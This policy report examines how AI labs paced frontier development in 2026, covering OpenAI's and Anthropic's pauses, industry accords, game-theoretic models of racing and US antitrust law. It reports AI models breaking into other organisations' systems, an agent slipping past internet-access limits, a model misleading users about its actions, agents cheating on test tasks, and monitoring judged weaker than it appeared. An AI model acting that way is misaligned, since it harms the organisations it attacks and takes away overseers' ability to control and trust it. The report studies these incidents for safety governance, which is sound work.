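China, the source of most leading open-weight models, may begin to control their release. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

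The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

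These rules could not withdraw weights people already have, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft appeared. But a licensing system would let Beijing delay or refuse later releases, even if it seldom did. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, outsiders would have to rely on K3.1 Pro until American open models surpassed it. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model was about three months behind K3.1 Pro in early December.

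## What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up by slowing in 2026, and how cautious their rivals are

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice in 2026, and Anthropic postponed training its next large model. These are the closest real cases to a lab throttling its research alone. Each step was short and left much of the company's other research running, so they are better evidence of what a lab gives up through a small restraint than of what would happen to a lab that stopped for a year.

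### OpenAI's two pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon reopened a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company also acted because it had early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might be good enough at hacking to count as "Critical". That is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

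OpenAI used the two-week pause to tighten security in its research environments, test them for weaknesses by attacking them, and extend its monitoring to more jobs. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the pause ended. Many jobs involving Astra also waited until engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Smaller training runs and product work continued throughout. OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

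On 20 September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) explains that an agent working on a search task had reached a public chatbot through a gap in the company's limits on internet access. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and restarted on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November the company was running frontier training without live internet access, and a central system could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

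During the September pause OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It was more persistent than its predecessor but did worse on alignment tests, which check how well a model follows what people want, and it misled users about its actions more often. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the end of November, so the gap in its releases was short.

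OpenAI estimates that monitoring, one of its new safeguards, takes about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. Experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in had probably used $4 million to $15 million of compute, a tiny fraction of OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion. Neither estimate includes the research that OpenAI did not do. According to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), Altman wrote that models due soon would still arrive but that the August pause would affect later ones.

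### Anthropic's delay, waiting period and halt on releases

Amodei announced Anthropic's measures on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large amount of data. Amodei writes, in the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. If the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer.

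Smaller-scale research continued, but with fewer people. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. These transfers may be the larger concession, because the staff are unavailable for capability research for as long as they stay in their new jobs.

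Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the model during that time if the company has judged it safe for internal use. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait. Anthropic has also halted the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, though it kept selling its existing ones, including Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. All of these measures were still in force in early December.

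Outsiders have little way to check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post by a software developer, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already mentioned the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raises a different doubt, that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one generation of models and would anyway have spent the next weeks on post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a useful one.

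Even a real delay to pretraining doesn't necessarily lower the share of compute that goes to research, because the company can use the same chips for experiments or for post-training its existing models.

### Why six weeks may buy only two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research does not stop. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

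While the training run waits, researchers keep finding better methods to use when it begins. The model that starts training in January should therefore be better than the one that would have started in November, which recovers part of the lost time. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call this an overhang, a stock of unused progress that lets a developer catch up quickly once a limit ends. They analyse a proposed cap on pretraining for all labs, but the mechanism is the same.

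Post-training also continues. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that fully automates AI research. That AI could then help build its successors. If they are right, AI progress doesn't have to wait for the next pretraining run.

By the arrival-date formula given earlier, stopping all capability research for six weeks would set a lab back by about 15 days at the start of the takeoff period. The two estimates come from different models, but the comparison suggests that continuing the rest of the research removes at least four fifths of the delay.

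Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that, in a note to the essay, he accepts that smaller-scale research will make up some of the delay, but not all of it. His figure is compatible with the forecasters' because he measures the delay in starting to train one model, while they measure the delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. But if the forecasters are right, Anthropic gave up very little of its position and the world gained very little time.

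The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland projects that if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The total can exceed 14 days because each new model starts helping with research two weeks late, which delays its successor, and these delays add up. They stay fairly small because researchers can meanwhile use the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

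An experiment that Anthropic dropped after one or two models would achieve much less than this.

### What followed for sales, shares and rivals

OpenAI had plenty of customers after its August pause. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September so many people were using Astra that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan, to keep capacity for existing ones. This is weak evidence that pausing does little commercial harm, because the August pause did not affect products already on sale, and any loss of customers would come later, when a delayed model would otherwise have been new.

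Investors were already unhappy with OpenAI's growth before it paused. Its revenue rose 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion. The pause did not cause that difference, because the quarter ended in June, before the Hugging Face break-in. But the difference may be why OpenAI kept its product work going during the pause.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos, its strongest model at the time, is better evidence of what a developer loses through restraint. The company held the model back from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches. Yet by the end of July, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. Losing part of its technical lead evidently did not stop its sales from growing quickly, although they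 might have grown faster with Mythos on sale. Anthropic was also free to use the model itself during the delay.

There are no sales figures yet for the latest measures. Scripps News reports that Amodei describes "costly delays" to models both inside the company and in the market. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that if a wider American slowdown did reduce revenue, the lost revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese labs.

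Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on 30 November, closing at $106.45, according to the television station WPXI. The rise is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because they could already have read about it in the 26 October prospectus. Anthropic disclosed there that it had put off pretraining "for more than a month" and warned that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors. Index funds also had to buy the shares on the day Amodei's essay came out, because MSCI, which compiles stock-market indexes, was adding them. The essay included good commercial news as well. Amodei wrote that Claude had sped up Anthropic's work on replacing outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

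Rivals' releases are also weak evidence of whether they sped up in response. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, so the model must have been almost ready when OpenAI stopped. Google released Gemini 4 Neon before Anthropic announced its delay, so that release cannot have been a response to the announcement. If a competitor decided to speed up because of Anthropic's delay, the effect would probably appear only in models released in 2027.

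There are some signs that restraint is spreading, mostly in words. After Amodei's first essay on pacing, on 12 September, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all supported the general idea. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Altman promised the same day to copy one of the essay's proposals, giving independent evaluators access comparable to that of employees. Another possible sign is that OpenAI's two pauses came before Anthropic disclosed its delay. But both companies had recently found their models breaking into other organisations, which could have led each to slow down independently.

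In August, Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

### Whether the rivals are less careful

The claim that a slowdown helps less careful developers depends on comparing how careful developers are. One source of evidence is the incidents that came to light between July and September. Models from four leading companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

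| Company | What its models broke into | How the incident came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intrusion, and OpenAI named its own models as the cause a week later |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and published the result on 30 July |
| Meta | One company | Meta said that a wrongly configured test had let the model reach the internet |
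| Google | Three companies, in May | Google disclosed the break-ins in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them |

Anthropic was fairly open, since it searched its own records and published what it found, but it did so nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, when every lab had reason to look. The number of break-ins is a poor measure of relative safety because a company that searches harder will find more. For the same reason, Musk's company SpaceXAI may be missing from the list only because nobody has looked.

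Tests that outsiders run on every company's models avoid this problem. Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. It measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

How often a model cheats is a poor guide to how careful its developer is. Judged by cheating rates alone, Anthropic would have good reason to worry about losing ground to SpaceXAI, some reason to worry about Google, and none to worry about OpenAI, whose model cheated about a fifth as often as Anthropic's. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, the highest rate of all, so the same company can produce one model that cheats fairly rarely and another that cheats very often. The tests also don't cover how well a lab protects its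 weights or what it lets its unreleased models do.

On 20 October, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

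A review of Anthropic alone cannot show whether OpenAI or Google is better or worse, but it makes it harder for Anthropic to treat its own caution as proven. The finding is also a reason to slow down, because a low risk that depends on limited capabilities will not last as the models improve.

Risk reports give another, rougher comparison. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google for publishing reports that reveal embarrassing facts about themselves, and worries that Meta or SpaceXAI could satisfy a reporting rule without disclosing much. This is one observer's judgement, which agrees with Gray Swan's figures about SpaceXAI but puts OpenAI and Anthropic in roughly the same group.

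UA.News reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing towards a self-improving superintelligence.

The evidence that rivals are less careful than Anthropic is therefore much stronger for some than for others. OpenAI and Google are closest behind Anthropic, so they are the most likely to gain from a short slowdown. The evidence that OpenAI is less careful is weak, and the evidence about Google is mixed. SpaceXAI looks clearly worse on the one test that includes it, but it would take the lead after an Anthropic slowdown only if the other labs also fell behind.

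### Clauses that depend on competitors

Some companies' safety policies let them relax their own rules if competitors are less careful. Before OpenAI lowers its safeguards, its *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, requires it to confirm that another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework again.

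These conditions prevent OpenAI from simply matching the least careful company, but one reckless release could still weaken safeguards elsewhere. Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, where it wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* originally committed the company to stop training if the required safeguards weren't ready. Under version 3, from February 2026, Anthropic would delay development for safety if it believed it had a significant lead, but could resume once it no longer did. The policy would therefore require Anthropic to give up at most its lead, and would not require it to stop at all if it had none.

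Tech Trenches describes Anthropic's offer in June to slow down if its rivals did as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. The delay Anthropic announced in November does not depend on what rivals do. It shows that a company can go further than its policy requires, but Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment have improved enough to resume.

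### Staying in front or spending the lead

The argument for staying in front is that a leading lab can do things for safety that a weaker one cannot. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", meaning that the company shows that responsible practices are workable and uses competition to spread them. For example, when candidates accept a job because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

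Altman's promise to admit independent evaluators is a good example of a practice spreading quickly, but it doesn't show that Anthropic needed to be ahead. Altman might have made the same promise if Anthropic had been a close second. The blogger thezvi argues that a lab can run a race to the top from second place or a shared first. By trying to lead in capability as well, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Independent evaluation has also weakened as it spread, since neither company has given its evaluators quite the access it promised, partly to protect commercial secrets.

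A leading lab may also have more influence on the law, but it can use that influence to benefit itself. A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October 2026. The bill would have overridden some state rules on AI, and an Anthropic policy lead said within days that the company would change that part. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would hold back its competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok finds this accusation unconvincing because companies usually seek such rules quietly over many years, while the debate about AI is public.

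Amodei's other reason for not stopping is to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. He says he believes companies can build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In thezvi's view, Amodei doesn't explain how the company would recognise when to stop.

Giving up some of a lead reduces risk only if the lab uses the time for something, and Amodei accepts this too. In his September essay, described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he writes that people can learn a lot from current models about how to build AI well, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

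Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, is more specific about when time is most useful. His *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes a "sweet spot" in which AI can help greatly with safety work but cannot yet overpower humanity. A lab that can slow down for only a few months would do best to wait for that stage, which agrees with the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing late in takeoff. But nobody can be sure when the stage begins or how long it lasts. A lab that waits too long may have an AI too dangerous to rely on, or may already have lost its lead.

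A single lab's lead is also much shorter than the time these arguments require. Six weeks is about a ninth of even one extra year. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's whole lead over China, so the AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

The risk a lab takes by giving up part of its lead depends on how much more likely it is than its rivals to develop AI safely. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, uses illustrative numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. He argues that stopping alone is a bad bet if Anthropic has an 80% chance of developing AI quickly without disaster and any other lab has only a 60% chance.

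With the same numbers, the conclusion is different for a short delay. In Gan's model of three equal labs, each month of delay lowers a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. A full six-week setback would reduce Anthropic's chance by about 2.3 points, all of which would go to rivals whose risk is 20 points higher, so the overall risk of disaster would rise by about half a percentage point. If Anthropic's initial chance of winning was one in three, it could offset that increase by using the six weeks to cut its own risk from 20% to about 18.5%. If the setback is actually only two or three days, the added risk is about 0.03 points, and almost any useful safety work would outweigh it.

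## Agreements among companies to slow together

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in 2026 without any promise that their rivals would follow. An agreement to slow together would improve on this only if it bound enough of those rivals, defined what they would limit, and exposed cheating before the cheater gained much from it.

In Gan's model, the effect of an agreement depends heavily on how many labs join. Suppose that three labs are racing, and that members cut their research share to 5% while the others stay at 50%. With the labs' hazards averaged, one member lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 67%, two lower it to 55%, and all three lower it to 40%. The last lab to join reduces the risk most, by 15 percentage points, so the agreement loses much of its benefit if even one lab stays out.

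### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document of 29 September 2026, has the best membership of any such agreement so far. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* reports that President Trump signed it with leaders of six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, OpenAI (represented by its president, Greg Brockman) and the chip company Nvidia. The six include all five developers that Epoch AI thinks have the most compute. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign.

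Each company agreed to put four layers of controls in place:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

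The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might later make sense to turn the four layers into law. They did not agree to limit research compute or the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties, and it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, might be able to punish companies that break their promises, because they made those promises in public. But the FTC could hold a company only to what it promised, so it could not object if a well-audited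 lab doubled its research compute.

### Why safety audits leave the race as fast

In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by arriving early. The audits could still make labs do more safety work, and Gan estimates the effect by raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%. If the labs kept their research share at 50%, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 46%, by a calculation from the model's equations. But the labs raise their research share to 75%, which cancels about a quarter of the safety gain, and the risk falls only to 54%.

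The companies speed up because the extra safety work has already removed some of the danger. Waiting another month therefore reduces the danger by less than before, while the commercial reward for being early has not changed. If the companies kept the same 25% safety share and followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

Improving safety research has a similar effect to doing more of it. If each month of safety work produced 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same speed. But the labs would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, which would bring the risk back up to 66%. For larger improvements, Gan finds that the labs' response offsets up to 34% of the reduction in risk.

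The size of this response is doubtful. A lab that uses 75% of its compute for research and 25% for safety has none left to serve customers. The labs in Gan's model do this only because the model leaves out revenue. A real lab would probably take some of the extra safety compute from research, so a strict audit regime might slow it a little. Gan also does not model whether auditors would find anything, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results.

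### Proposals to limit capability or compute

Amodei's September essay came closer to limiting research compute. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, describes the essay's plan for developers in democratic countries. The developers would agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer could proceed. They could also limit training compute, the kinds of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. A limit on training compute alone would miss the rest of research compute, which goes to agents and small experiments. The limit on using AI to improve AI would cover the agents.

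Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a ceiling on capability instead. In a 22 November essay, he asked developers to commit to common limits and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He did not specify a first limit or a starting date. As an example of a milestone, he gave an alternative to the current practice of reading a model's reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Altman backed the proposal, and on 30 November he and Brockman also proposed limits.

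Pachocki would base the ceiling partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He is not proposing that range as the ceiling.

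A ceiling on capability does not directly restrict research compute. A lab below the ceiling could put all its chips into capability research. A lab at the ceiling could keep looking for better training methods and use them all once the ceiling rose, which is the overhang that Larsen and colleagues warn about. However, efficiency gains weaken a limit on compute but not a capability ceiling, because a lab that learns to train the same model with half the chips still has to stop at the same capability level.

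Perplexity is also hard to turn into a rule. Labs use different data, so their figures are comparable only if all the models take the same test. Post-training can make a model much more capable without changing the perplexity measured after pretraining, which is why Pachocki wants to combine several measures. A ceiling would also give labs a reason to make their models look weaker than they are, so outsiders would need to run the tests.

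According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. They promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Call does not address research compute. Google and Meta did not sign.

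### How a conditional commitment works

Anthropic's offer to slow down if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same is a conditional commitment. The following example shows how such an offer can change what a rival does, using invented monthly payoffs for two equal labs, with lab A's payoff first.

| | B throttles | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A throttles | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

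These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Without any commitment, both labs race and get 2, though both would prefer 3.

Now suppose B promises to throttle whenever it can confirm that A is throttling, and to race otherwise. If B can see A's choice at once, A can no longer get 4 by racing, because B would race too. A now gets 3 if it throttles and 2 if it races, so it throttles. B risks nothing by making the promise, since it still gets 2 if A races. If the danger is high enough that each lab already prefers to throttle when the other does, as in the stag hunt described earlier, the promise only has to reassure A that B will throttle too.

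Such an agreement can fail if B takes too long to notice that A is cheating. Suppose the labs agree to throttle for 12 months, which is worth 36 to each. If A races from the start and B notices after two months, A gets 4 a month for two months and 2 a month for the remaining ten, a total of 28. If B takes eight months to notice, A gets 40, which is more than it would get by throttling. A breaks even if B takes six months, half the length of the agreement.

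A fixed end date makes cheating more tempting. Even with a two-month delay in detection, either lab would gain by cheating during the last four months, and a lab that expects its rival to do this has a reason to cheat earlier. Pachocki's idea of lifting a limit when safety research reaches a milestone has the advantage that nobody knows the final month in advance.

The example also leaves out the lead that a lab keeps after its rival discovers it has cheated. In Gan's contest, a two-month lead improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 16%.

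Rivals would have trouble noticing if a company broke its promise to throttle, because outsiders cannot see how a company divides its compute. A lab that moves chips from customers to research keeps using the same data centres and probably about as much electricity. Publishing the division, as Anthropic has proposed, would help, but a competitor would want independent confirmation. The evaluators that Amodei wants inside each company could provide it, as could the accord's outside auditors if the companies had them check compute as well as safety controls.

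The labs would also need common rules for classifying their work. Safety research often improves capabilities too, and a company could meet a limit on its research share by relabelling some of its experiments.

Conditional promises have two further problems, even when each lab can see what the others are doing. If each lab has promised only to follow the other, both can keep racing without breaking their word, so someone must set a starting date. And if a lab will slow only when every rival does, any one rival can block the slowdown. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports, for example, that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, responded to the calls for a slowdown without endorsing them. He argued that labs already have strong reasons to fix their models' behaviour, since customers won't buy a dangerous product. A lab could get around a holdout by promising a small throttle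 if one rival joined and a deeper one if more did.

Leading and trailing labs will also disagree about what to limit. An equal cut in research share tends to preserve their current order, which suits the leader. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, the leader waits while the trailing firm continues at full speed, and both slow together once they are level. Pachocki's ceiling would work similarly, because the leader would reach it first and have to stop while the others caught up.

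### What American competition law allows

The details that make such a promise credible could also get the companies into legal trouble. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se", meaning that the companies' reasons don't matter. A court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction of output.

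Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on that model, and other developers pause work on similar ones until someone has dealt with the danger. Labs that each decide for themselves whether to pause face little legal risk, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. A formal pact carries a much higher risk of per se illegality. Separate contracts between each lab and a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products. Felstead points out that the commitment, notification, verification and consequences for cheating that make a pause effective also help a plaintiff prove there was an agreement.

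Safety may not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. The Supreme Court considered a ban on competitive bidding among engineers in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and judges may not decide that a particular industry would be safer without it. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product.

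Companies have more freedom to do research and set standards together than to agree to slow down. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting work by the rule of reason. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for a pacing agreement. It advises that a court would view labs that agree to slow down very differently from labs that invest jointly in safety research but set their own timetables. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the campaign group Public Knowledge, similarly thinks the labs have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, when they could have talked about joint safety protocols that happened to delay releases, Clubic reports.

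Specialists disagree about whether a pacing agreement would be illegal. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. In his view, the law protects them as "ancillary restraints", limits that companies accept as part of a legitimate joint project. This argument is stronger for a pause tied to a specific failed test than for a general cut in research compute, because a general cut is harder to connect to a joint project.

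On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They want damages of three times their losses and an order to stop. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. They also cite Amodei's remark that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that he knew the risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one as evidence of intent.

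If a court accepted that reasoning, announcing a conditional commitment would be legally risky. A lab that publicly said "we will slow if you do" would be making an offer, and a rival that then slowed could be accepting it. The unilateral steps that OpenAI and Anthropic took would remain legally safer, though they achieve much less.

### Exemptions, guidance and laws

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown. As the title suggests, the administration was hostile to the request.

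Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggested that the Justice Department promptly issue business review letters, in which it tells a company whether it would challenge a plan. Another warned that the agencies should not weigh safety against lost competition, because they lack the expertise and because the engineers' case may forbid it.

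The DOJ and FTC have little current guidance on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and began asking the public about a replacement in February 2026, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. In the old guidelines, the agencies promised not to challenge most collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. The leading AI developers' combined share would almost certainly exceed that. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, wants rule-of-reason treatment for joint safety testing and standards, with explicit safe harbours where appropriate.

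Guidance would reduce the risk without removing it, because even if federal agencies promised not to sue, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs such as the four consumers still could. A law that required every developer to stop at a given threshold would largely solve the problem, because a company that obeys a legal order is not conspiring with its competitors.

### Whether an agreement would shut out newcomers

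Many critics think the leading companies want an exemption for their own benefit. David Sacks called it a pretext for building a cartel and described OpenAI and Anthropic as a duopoly. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. One of the Chamber's experts points to a long history of industries that set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller developers already had a related complaint in August, when the White House met the largest AI companies about rules for frontier models and kept the rulebook private.

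An agreement could hurt a newcomer. The members might require audits that only a large company can afford, or write standards around their own methods. If they used the chips withheld from research to serve customers, a start-up would also find it harder to win sales.

The effect of such an agreement on competition depends on its design. A ceiling on capability restricts only the labs that reach it, so a newcomer could keep improving until it caught up. This would help newcomers compete, which is one reason to doubt that a capability ceiling is a disguised cartel. Gan distinguishes agreements on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. Felstead likewise wants a narrow legal mechanism, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

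The members would still have a safety reason to worry about newcomers. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs and 75% with three, so keeping a third lab out would both lower the risk and protect the other two from competition. Because exclusion would have both effects, a court could not infer the members' motives from either one. The companies could answer much of the objection by letting any developer join on equal terms and applying the burdensome obligations only near the frontier. They would also need someone outside the industry to define "near the frontier."

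## Limits on research compute set by one government

A national law would bind developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement, and it would largely remove the antitrust problem. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published the most detailed designs for such a law, a set of four options. The group proposes starting with the simplest option and moving to harder ones as the government learns to run them, using either the second or the third but not both.

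### Pauses and minimum shares

The first option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could require companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers and to leave any spare chips idle. Auditors would have to check for only one kind of use. Progress would slow at once, whatever stage the models had reached, although companies could prepare by generating training data before the pause began. The group treats this as a stopgap until the government can enforce a rule that lets training resume.

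Under the second option, each company would use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. These limits are shares of a company's total compute, so it could regain some research compute by buying more chips.

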